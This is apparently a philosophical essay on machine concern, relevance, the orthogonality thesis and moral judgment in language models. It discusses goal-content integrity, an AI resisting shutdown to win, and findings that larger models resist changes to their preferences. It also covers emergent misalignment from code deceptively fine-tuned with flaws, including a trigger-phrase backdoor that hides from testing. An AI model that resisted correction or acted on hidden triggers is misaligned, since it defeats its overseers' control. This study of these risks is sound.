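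They do so partly through a calculation called attention. For each word, the network produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process "wet", it multiplies the query for "wet" by the key for each earlier word, number by number, and adds up the results. The total is that word's score. In symbols:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from getting too large. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are only two words, and "raincoat" scores 3 and "bathtub" 1. Then e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ about 2.7, so "raincoat" gets a weight of 0.88 and "bathtub" 0.12. The network adds up the values in those proportions, so what it does next depends mostly on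 the value for "raincoat". A large model does this many times in every layer, and training has adjusted the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values to improve its predictions.

No further rule is needed to pick out the relevant rules, so Dreyfus's regress never starts. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026), who is sympathetic to Dreyfus, admits that this appears to solve the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) poses the frame problem to language models as a written question. This makes the problem easier, because whoever wrote the question has already decided which facts to mention. Dennett's robot, for example, would have had a better chance if someone had told it that there was a bomb on the wagon.

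If Dreyfus meant that no machine could handle everyday relevance without concern, and language models have no concern, he was wrong, because they can handle it. But he was mainly arguing against the belief that intelligence consists in following explicit rules, and that argument has held up rather well. AI researchers had most of their success with common sense after they stopped trying to write it down in explicit rules.

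Defenders of the argument can also say that the concern came from the people who wrote the text. People write about a sister who died in surgery and seldom about ceiling tiles. A model trained on their writing learns what people find worth mentioning. Mitchell says language models get the world "on a silver platter" in this form. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, likewise emphasise patterns in how people use language.

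Borrowing is very likely part of the explanation, but it doesn't save the original conclusion, because a borrowed sense of what is relevant can work as well as one's own. The doctor also learned much of what is relevant from textbooks and older colleagues, and nobody says that the doctor is therefore only borrowing their concern. Borrowing could still explain some failures. If a model depends on what people have found worth writing down, it should do worse where they have written little, such as in an unfamiliar job or with a patient whose priorities are unusual.

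Some systems can learn what is relevant without human writing. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and had to discover which features of a position mattered. Its developers supplied the rules and defined winning, so Jaeger would say that it operated in a "small world", where every problem is well defined. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and much of the work is finding out what the problem is. AlphaZero shows that a system can learn relevance from a goal alone, but only where someone has already made the goal precise.

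Others give up the claim about relevance but keep the one about judgment. Shakeri grants that the engineering works, but argues that attention calculates relevance without caring about it, by scoring every word on one scale. A model can assign 60% confidence to one interpretation and 40% to another, but he says it can't recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability, or that sometimes the right response is not to optimise at all.

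The hospital assistant might well write that Mrs Hale's choice isn't something to optimise. If Shakeri accepts that as recognition, his claim is false. If he replies that it's only another calculated output, no answer the assistant gave could count against his claim. Similarly, the success of reckoning systems doesn't refute Smith, who expected them to become astonishingly powerful. But each time a task thought to require judgment turns out to need only reckoning, caring is needed to explain success at fewer tasks.

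### A reward or a need of its own

If concern is what machines lack, perhaps engineers could supply it. Developers already train many systems with rewards. A reward is usually a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights, though the word suggests something the system enjoys. A language model doesn't receive anything, and when training ends and the rewards stop, it keeps behaving as it did. Its reward is therefore more like the standard a breeder uses to choose sheepdogs than a treat given to a dog.

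However, sheepdogs bred this way do want to herd. The breeder's standard came from outside the dogs, but it helped produce animals to which something matters. Similarly, a reward chosen by developers isn't itself the system's concern, but training with it might still produce concern. Which final goals training could produce is a separate question.

A simulated need looks more promising. A creature in a computer game might have an energy level that falls as it moves and rises when it eats, with the program deleting it at zero. Critics object that the programmer could just as easily have deleted it at 100, because nothing in the way the creature works makes a low number bad for it. A robot that looks for a charger when its battery runs down is a better case, since it does stop working without electricity. But unlike an animal that has starved to death, the robot can sit for a year with a flat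 battery and work again once recharged.

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio responded to this difficulty by proposing robots made of soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors throughout to monitor their condition. Such a robot would have to protect itself to keep working, and they thought it might develop something like feelings, reflecting how well it was doing. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) suggests that computers might one day give a damn if their designers made them more responsive to time and to their own limits.

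This wouldn't satisfy Jaeger, because such a robot still wouldn't make its own parts. Tom Froese and Shigeru Taguchi raised a different worry, also in 2019. If a robot's circuits and sensors already determine everything it does, then whether something is bad for the robot seems to make no further difference to its behaviour. They thought meaning might affect what living systems do, because the physical workings of those systems don't fully determine their behaviour. But if the worry is sound, it also applies to people, unless human brains are undetermined in a way that lets meaning affect behaviour, and nobody has shown that they are.

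Functionalists disagree with these critics about what caring is. They think that to care about something is to be in a state that holds attention, resists distraction, guides learning and makes one give up other things. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* may help them more than it helps Dreyfus, because if a value is a filter for relevance, a machine with a suitable filter already has part of what caring requires. Critics reply that a machine could have all this and still only simulate caring, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Functionalists think caring is more like addition, which a simulated calculator still does correctly.

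A filing cabinet contains information but understands nothing. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman argued that even an ordinary computer has a significant subset of the features of human understanding. He considered it a matter of definition whether a machine with more of them would "really" understand. That seems right if we already agree on everything the machine can do. But a definition can't settle whether a machine without concern would handle Mrs Hale's case worse than one with it, because that depends on what the machines would do.

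Sloman thought an ethical question would remain even after the dispute about definitions was over. Anyone who built the robot Man and Damasio described, and believed that damage really was bad for it, would have to ask whether damaging it in a test was acceptable.

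## Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

Such a robot would pursue some ends and not others, whether or not damage would matter to it, and those ends might be good, bad or pointless. Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip machine would turn everything it could reach, including people, into paperclips. Many people reply that anything so intelligent would realise that paperclips aren't worth it, which assumes that intelligence limits the goals a system can have.

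### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating digits of pi for ever. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent's position on one axis does not limit its position on the other. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

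"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long if it could alter itself.

Bostrom's main reason is that a planner can search for the best plan in the service of any goal. In decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

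EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s), summed over every possible outcome s.

P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and U(s) measures how good that outcome is by the agent's standard. Intelligence improves the probability estimates and the search for actions. U represents the goal, and the formula works for any U.

Suppose a planner predicts that an operation would give Mrs Hale an 80% chance of living another year and a 20% chance of dying that day. If she goes home instead, it predicts she will live for three weeks. If U counts the days she lives, the operation scores 0.8 × 365, or 292, and going home scores 21. If U counts only days on which the hospital has respected her refusal, the operation scores 0 and going home still scores 21. Changing U switches the planner's recommendation from the operation to going home, even though its predictions and method of calculation stay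 the same.

Bostrom also draws support from Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a very intelligent machine could believe that turning people into paperclips is wrong and still do it. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs can motivate action by themselves, a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh them, or a machine might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. A machine might even work so differently from us that it had nothing like beliefs or desires.

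Bostrom also does not claim that every goal is rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be superb at planning. *General purpose intelligence*, which defends the thesis, says that the word "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be better.

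This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend but less surprising, since we wouldn't expect skill at reaching whatever goal one has to determine the goal. Critics have to show that nobody could be very skilled at this without also having some other ability that does affect goals.

### Possible, buildable or likely

People use the thesis to make claims of different strengths. The weakest is that a highly intelligent agent with a bizarre goal is logically possible, meaning only that its description contains no contradiction. A stronger claim is that engineers could build one. A third is that the training methods developers use are likely to produce one, or at least that greater intelligence does not make a system more likely to have good goals.

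A printing press can print any sequence of letters, including a million random ones. But hardly any books in a library are like that, because people write books for others to read. To predict what the next book will be like, studying authors is much more useful than studying printing presses.

Bostrom argues that it is logically possible for any level of intelligence to go with any goal. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal may still be hard in practice, even for someone who knows how to build the intelligence.

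The planner also gives some support to the claim that engineers could build such agents. With a small change, a program that finds the fastest route to the airport will find the slowest. But nobody has built a general intelligence with a separate component where an engineer can set any goal. A language model has no such component. If it has goals, they depend on billions of weights that training has adjusted for many purposes at once.

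*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* cites evidence from human history, including the cases of Oswald Teichmüller, a brilliant mathematician and committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist who ran lethal experiments on prisoners. These cases show that people who are highly intelligent by human standards can have terrible aims. But a handful of cases can't show that intelligence and ethics are unrelated, even in people, and these men still had recognisably human aims rather than arbitrary ones such as counting sand.

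### Two kinds of intelligence?

The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. It is one premise of a well-known argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, a risk that humanity will become extinct. As Müller and Cannon (2021) state the argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.

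Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and so includes the ability to reflect on goals. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find ways to reach goals. This change of meaning makes the argument invalid.

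They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. They doubt the orthogonality thesis if both premises are about general intelligence, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they don't see how the machine would get out of control. A chess program chooses the best move on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who keeps working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that could rethink the problem as the general does should also be able to consider whether its goal is worth pursuing.

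Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. People who fear AI suppose that such a machine could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They apparently don't suppose it could work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to assume the machine could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

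In a reply published the same year, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) accepts that the machine could consider all these thoughts, but denies that it would have to agree with them or act on them. A more intelligent agent can be less likely to reach a conclusion, because it is better at avoiding false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He suggests that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", so it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

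That is a strange meaning for "better", and a machine that understood English would know that people don't use the word that way. Häggström's stronger reply is that if "better" means something independent of the machine's goal, such as more pleasure and less suffering in the world, the machine may well agree that killing everyone would make things worse. It would carry on anyway, because it isn't trying to make things better in that sense. He concludes that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence, and he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

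Readers who discussed the paper with its authors online made a similar objection. One of them imagined that a player's children and everyone else are locked in a secret prison, that the "people" she meets are unconscious simulations, and that the prisoners will go free only if White wins a certain game of Go. She would bribe or disable her opponent without hesitation. She could still understand the idea of honourable play, but it wouldn't affect what she did. The example shows that an overriding goal can make other considerations irrelevant, but not that winning at Go could itself be the overriding goal, because the player wants to win for her children's sake.

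The authors answered that they interpret the orthogonality thesis to mean that an agent *cannot* consider whether its goal is good. Bostrom's wording contains no such claim. They also agreed that they had taken the argument to claim that superintelligent AI would definitely escape human control, and that the argument might not need so strong a premise. They maintained that a purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited.

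Häggström and the readers are right that a machine could understand an objection to its goal without being moved by it. But Müller and Cannon's general is still a problem for the standard argument. It is easy to describe a planner with a fixed U, or a machine that understands the world well enough to outwit everyone in it, but harder to show that one machine could be both.

Even if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, most goals don't mention harming people. To get from strange goals to danger, Bostrom needs the further thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would probably seek some of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these increase the chances of achieving almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin grants that there may be no limits on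 an intelligent agent's goals but questions the step from there to danger. That step depends on what it is for something to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither of two leading accounts of promotion supports it.

On one of these accounts, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable than some alternative would, so we have to decide which alternative to compare it with. Seizing a power station might give the paperclip machine a better chance than doing nothing, but a worse chance than paying its electricity bill. Bostrom could say that an agent compares all its plans and chooses the best. He would then have to show that the best plan is often harmful, which depends on what else the machine could do and how people would respond.

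### Does reflecting on a goal give a reason to change it?

Suppose the paperclip machine considers changing its goal to preserving ecosystems. Häggström points out that it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips, and by that standard it should almost certainly keep the goal it has. An agent will usually do more for its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity.

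There are exceptions, in which an agent's existing goal gives it a reason to change that goal. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the other machine will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip machine expects more paperclips if it agrees, so it changes its goal. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or drop part of a complicated goal to save memory.

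The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that, if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, not simply maximizing paperclips. He admits this answer is a little circular, since it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which someone like Lindenfors doubts.

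People do seem to acquire better final goals. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives the example of Scrooge, who comes to value company over money. Petersen thinks "happiness" is too vague a goal for us to explain the change by saying that Scrooge always wanted to be happy and only learned a better way to achieve it. Häggström suspects that people are flexible partly because they are confused about what their final goals are, if they have any.

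People can also have reason to change their goals without having been confused about them. A doctor may want both to prolong her patients' lives and to respect their wishes. If a patient refuses a life-prolonging operation, these aims conflict, and the doctor has a reason to ask herself what she wanted from each. Reflection can change her aims because each gives her a standard for criticising the other. A planner with one exact goal has no such standard, however well it can reflect. So conflicting or vague goals may give an agent a reason to change them, but the ability to reflect doesn't by itself.

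Language models learn from the writing of millions of people who wanted different things, so if they have goals at all, their goals are probably more like the doctor's than the planner's. This makes their goals more likely to change, but not necessarily for the better. For example, an official who cares about both honesty and promotion can resolve a conflict between them by giving up honesty.

### Would a coherent agent be ethical?

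Petersen argues that a superintelligence might become ethical because goals are vague. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ordinary paperclips that will never hold any paper because all the paper has been turned into paperclips. No programmer could answer every such question beforehand, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

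Learning a final goal requires a standard for correcting it, but that standard then seems to be the real final goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He proposes coherence as the standard, which means adjusting goals and beliefs, any of which can be revised, until they fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide learning but too formal to count as another goal.

Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, think that anyone who acts on a consistent policy is already committed to morality. Allan Gibbard objected that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could try to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen accepts that the Kantian view is highly controversial, so he adds an argument about software. A machine that makes plans has to cooperate with its future selves. Because software can be copied, the machine will see no sharp line between a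 future version of itself and a descendant with the same goal. Looking back, it will also see itself as continuing its designers' projects, and their projects as continuing other people's. To learn its own goal, it would therefore try to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is close to ethical reasoning. It would also learn that its designers wanted paperclips that people could use.

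But knowing where a goal came from doesn't give an agent a reason to serve whatever produced it. Natural selection gave people sexual desire because it spreads genes, and people who know this still use contraception. The lack of a sharp line is also a weak argument, because we can tell noon from midnight even though no sharp line separates day from night.

Petersen admits that his argument doesn't cover simple goals. A programmer might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size exactly, leaving the machine nothing to learn about its goal. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, a figure based on judgement rather than calculation. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) still lists as unsolved the problem of how an intelligent system could learn its final values.

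Moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral truths, may hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover that killing people is wrong, and so not do it. Häggström notes that this requires more than realism. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to learn the moral truths, and knowing them must compel it to act on them. The view that moral judgement motivates by itself is called internalism. Häggström calls the three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but he doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

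Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that those who appeal to internalism misunderstand what it implies. Internalists often claim only that someone who judges an act to be wrong has some motive not to do it. A smoker may sincerely judge that she ought to stop, feel some pull to stop, and still light another cigarette. A machine might likewise have a weak motive to spare people and a much stronger one to make paperclips. Dung also says that opponents of the orthogonality thesis need to do more than show that a superintelligence would reason well about morality. They need to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals.

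A stronger form of internalism says that no fully rational agent who grasps a moral truth could act against it. Bostrom answers that his thesis is consistent with this view, because a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever ability is needed to grasp moral truths fully. But if ordinary reasoning is enough to discover moral truths, it is hard to see how a machine that reasoned better than anyone about everything else could miss them.

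A machine that obeyed the moral truth might not be safe for people either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's argument that if pleasure were the only good, a superintelligence might convert all matter, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested giving it almost the whole accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves.

### Intelligence that comes with values

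These replies describe hypothetical agents, whereas *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, starts from animals. On its account, knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms survive, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". A bat's echolocation, for example, picks out insects to catch, obstacles to avoid and space to fly through.

The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models either, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. According to the paper, a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production has zero probability of proposing human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in ordinary writing makes that a plausible next step. The paper also argues that a system that judged every step by a single goal would have too many possibilities to evaluate. With a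 vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers.

But a system with a single goal doesn't have to evaluate every possibility. The paper estimates that a game of chess could go in about 4 × 10^88 ways, yet AlphaZero, whose only goal was winning, still learned what to ignore. A fair reply would be that chess, unlike the world, has fixed rules. That would be a reason to think a paperclip maximizer is hard to build, but not that it is impossible.

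The history of animals likewise shows how only one kind of intelligence arose. Other kinds could arise differently, just as cars use wheels although evolution gave fast land animals legs. The paper's argument is stronger on what training on human text is likely to produce. Even there, a probability of zero is too low, because human text includes villains' speeches as well as ethics textbooks, and a model learns to continue both.

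### Goals in trained models

Experiments on language models can test what training tends to produce. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose the one they preferred. They then checked whether a model's choices fitted a single scale of utility. Each outcome x had an average utility μₓ and some random variation σₓ, and the probability of choosing x over y was:

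P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the difference between the averages into a probability. The probability is 0.5 if two outcomes have the same average, and it approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other's.

Models that scored higher on a general knowledge benchmark tended to make choices that fit this formula better. More capable models also contradicted themselves less. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three options tested produced a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But coherent preferences weren't always good ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued the lives of people in some countries much more than those in others. Larger models were also less favourable to having their preferences changed, as we would expect from goal-content integrity.

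This is some evidence that capability and the structure of preferences are connected in practice, but weaker evidence about goals. The models had to choose between outcomes even when it might have been sensible to say that neither was better, and a person can fill in a questionnaire consistently without acting on her answers. More capable models also had more similar preferences in the study. They may have been converging on something, but they had also learned from much of the same text.

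In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers classed about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The retrained model gave misaligned answers less often on a wider set of questions.

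Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So flawed code wasn't enough by itself, and the assistant apparently also had to be deceiving someone who had asked for help. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions mostly when the phrase was present, so a test without the phrase could easily have missed the problem.

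The result supports part of the evolutionary argument. The model seems to have learned from human writing that some kinds of bad conduct go together, so training in one of them brought out others. Developers can't assume that changing one goal will leave the rest alone. But in this case the connection made the model's conduct worse. Training on a few thousand examples of code probably didn't change GPT-4o's intelligence much, and its intelligence didn't prevent the change in conduct.

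Both experiments used models that people have actually trained, so they provide evidence about which goals training is likely to produce, but not about whether an intelligent agent with a terrible goal is logically possible. If every capable model so far had been kind, that would be a good reason to expect the next one to be kind, provided that its developers trained it in much the same way. But it wouldn't show that an intelligent and cruel machine is logically impossible.

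A hospital also learns little from that possibility about the assistant it is thinking of buying. It needs to know how the developers trained the assistant and how such training has affected other models. If a few thousand of the training examples had shown an assistant recommending the wrong dose and hiding the risk, the hospital would need to test the assistant's answers about Mrs Hale's refusal as well as its answers about drugs.

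## Can a system judge well without valuing anything?

If the hospital tests the assistant on Mrs Hale's case, someone will have to mark an answer such as "It would be cruel to keep asking her to change her mind." Doctors routinely urge patients to accept treatment, and usually nobody calls it cruel, so the examiner has to see what would make it cruel here. "Cruel" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Some philosophers think that nobody can apply such a concept to new cases without sharing the outlook behind it, or at least imagining what it would be like to share it. If they are right, we should expect a machine that can do neither to misapply the concept in some cases.

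### McDowell's outsider

The argument comes from a 1981 paper in which the philosopher John McDowell criticised non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts. Many non-cognitivists divided the use of a word like "cruel" into two parts: noticing a feature that the act has regardless of anyone's feelings, and disapproving of the act for having it.

McDowell considered an outsider watching a community use one of its moral words. If the word referred to a feature that existed regardless of how anyone felt, the outsider could learn to spot that feature and predict how people would use the word in new cases, without sharing the community's admiration or disapproval, or even trying to make sense of it. McDowell doubted that an outsider could always predict the word's use this way.

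The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument with the word "chaste". An outsider who knew nothing of the ideas about sex behind the word might hear people call a nun, a faithful husband and a plain grey dress chaste, but couldn't tell from these examples whether they would also call a widow who remarried chaste. Bernard Williams, the British philosopher who introduced the phrase "thick concept", thought an anthropologist could learn to predict how a community uses such a word without accepting the community's values, but would have to "grasp imaginatively" the word's evaluative point.

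In *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, Blomberg (2007) finds the argument remarkably weak for one that philosophers use so often, because it rests on an intuition about what the outsider could do. The philosopher R. M. Hare had the opposite intuition. He thought a person who saw nothing to admire in kindness could still recognise the qualities that people called kind, and predict that they would also call someone with very similar qualities kind. Blomberg answers that Hare assumed what he needed to prove, that kind people are alike in some way that someone could see without understanding why others value kindness. But Blomberg adds that McDowell's supporters haven't clearly explained how imagining the point of a value differs from holding it.

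### Taking "cruel" apart

One could answer McDowell by specifying the descriptive part of "cruel". Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, considers "causes deep suffering" and rejects it. Before anaesthetics, every operation caused great pain, but surgeons weren't normally cruel. And someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain.

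Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, replied to McDowell that an evaluative word needn't have a single descriptive feature behind it. He thought "funny" has none. We can still use it consistently, because it bothers us if we laugh at one joke but not another and can't find a difference between them. But he thought "cruel" and "courageous" do have a recognisable descriptive part. Everyone knows roughly what sort of thing a courageous person does, and that people usually approve of it.

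Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that we can't apply the important thick concepts without evaluating something, but they argue that these concepts can still be analysed. On their account, cruelty is roughly a bad trait that involves causing some evil out of desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons weren't cruel, because they neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it. The corrupter is cruel if the loss of a great talent is an evil. We have to know what counts as an evil to apply the word, but general concepts such as good and bad are enough for that.

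Elstein and Hurka analyse courage similarly, as accepting harm for the sake of goods greater than the harm. Someone who risks his life to keep a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy. By this standard, whether Mrs Hale is brave or foolhardy to refuse the operation depends on how good it would be for her to spend her last weeks at home. Her surgeon and her son could disagree about how good that would be even if they agreed on every medical fact.

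McDowell's argument is therefore strong against anyone who thinks a description alone determines what "cruel" applies to, but not against Elstein and Hurka. On either view, a machine would need much the same ability to tell good from bad, or at least to tell what other people consider good and bad.

### Simplicity and coherence

Putnam also argued that people can't reason about facts without relying on values. If two theories have predicted every observation so far equally well, scientists will prefer the simpler one, or the one that fits better with the rest of what they know. Putnam called simplicity and coherence epistemic values because we use them to decide what we ought to believe.

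We can't justify valuing simplicity and coherence just by checking how often simple theories have turned out to be true. We would have to rely on the same values again to decide which theories were true and which records of the past to trust. Putnam thinks this circular justification is good enough for most of us. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, wanted to separate facts sharply from values. He spent years trying to reduce the choice of hypotheses to an algorithm, but didn't succeed.

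Machines now routinely choose hypotheses by algorithm. Engineers often penalise a neural network for large weights, which tends to favour simpler solutions. But somebody had to decide to favour simplicity, and Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence shows that what counts as simple can depend on the language we choose. So Putnam seems right that a system needs some standard of good reasoning. The system itself need not value anything, though, because the penalty works whether or not simplicity matters to the network.

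Valuing simplicity in theories wouldn't make a system kind. Putnam accepts that epistemic values such as simplicity serve the aim of describing the world correctly, which is a different concern from that of ethical values. He mainly wanted to show that value judgements can be reasonable or unreasonable, just as scientific ones can. Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip machine would need good standards for choosing between theories of metallurgy, but those standards wouldn't stop it from using people as raw material.

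### Predicting what people will say

Predicting a verdict, giving good reasons for it and being moved by those reasons are different abilities, and McDowell's argument is mainly about prediction. A registrar who has sat through forty meetings of the hospital's ethics committee may know exactly what it will say about Mrs Hale. A colleague who joined yesterday may be worse at predicting the committee's verdict but better at explaining why it should respect her refusal. Either of them may explain this well and then do whatever is easiest to defend in court.

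An early test was Delphi, a language model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021. They had trained it on about 1.7 million human moral judgements about everyday situations. Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported that people who checked its answers to new cases accepted about 92% of them. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and killing one to please your child as wrong. But users found that adding "if it makes everybody happy" could lead it to rate even genocide as okay.

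Delphi could predict many verdicts without, as far as anyone knows, caring about bears or children. But it differed somewhat from McDowell's outsider, who sees which acts people condemn and doesn't try to understand why. Language models learn from novels, sermons and letters of complaint in which people explain what is wrong with cruelty, and learning to predict such writing may have given them something like the imaginative grasp that Williams thought an anthropologist needed.

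Delphi's success also doesn't show that "cruel" has a separate descriptive part. Blomberg mentions the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's argument that neural-network models of cognition show how someone could learn a concept even if the things it applied to shared no descriptive feature. So a network might predict uses of the word perfectly even though nobody could say in neutral terms what it was detecting.

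Language models are a more serious problem for Putnam's stronger claim that no one could acquire a thick concept without ever having shared the relevant ethical point of view. Either language models have shared such a point of view, or something can use "cruel" quite well without having shared one. Putnam could reply that the models have learned when people use the word but haven't acquired the concept. In that case, though, the ability to apply the word to new cases would no longer show that someone had the concept, and McDowell's argument gives that ability a lot of weight.

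Predicting people's verdicts is also different from judging correctly. Elstein and Hurka point out that to know what a community calls just, we need to know which distributions it thinks are good, but to know what is just, we need to know which ones are good. Tasioulas (2022) makes a related objection to treating ethics as predicting and satisfying people's preferences in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*. On that view, the preferences of enough bloodthirsty Romans could outweigh those of the few Christians being fed to the lions. Many doctors in 1950 thought it kinder not to tell patients that they were dying, so a machine that predicted those doctors perfectly would have kept the truth from Mrs Hale.

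### Giving good reasons

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the 900 raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and about equally nuanced. In another part of the research, people preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small.

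The word "perceived" in the title matters because the study measured readers' opinions of the answers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such results, given how difficult the column's questions are. Readers may also reward style, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about a similar study. That study used ten pairs of answers and took the human ones from undergraduates. Appiah is a much stronger opponent than an undergraduate, but readers' opinions still don't show whose reasons were better.

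Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to assess models' reasons directly. They object that most tests point out the morally important features in advance and then check only the verdict. Their own test measures whether a model identifies those features, weighs them, explains why they matter, reaches a coherent judgement and notices when it needs more information. On ready-made cases, the models generally did better than people without philosophical training. When the researchers mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than those people.

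This somewhat supports the idea that a system will have trouble finding what matters if nothing matters to it. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that some recent studies overstated the models' failures, because the marking schemes left out reasonable points that the models had made. When the researchers asked leading models to write marking schemes, the models' schemes covered 83–89% of the considerations in the human-written ones.

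A model that can write most of a marking scheme can identify many of the reasons that count, but it may not be able to tell how much each should count. A list of reasons in Mrs Hale's case might include her age, her calmness, her sister's death and her wish to go home, but someone would still have to decide whether her fear of dying on the operating table made her refusal less free. A model may also list all these reasons but base its advice on something else.

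### Moral performance and moral competence

In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that models' advice could depend on how a question was worded. They first compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and they preferred inaction more strongly than people did when a moral rule conflicted with the greater good.

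In a second study, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", but people did not. If a nurse asked such a model whether she should report a colleague's mistake, it might say no, but it might also say no if she asked whether she should keep quiet about it, so its advice would depend on how she worded the question.

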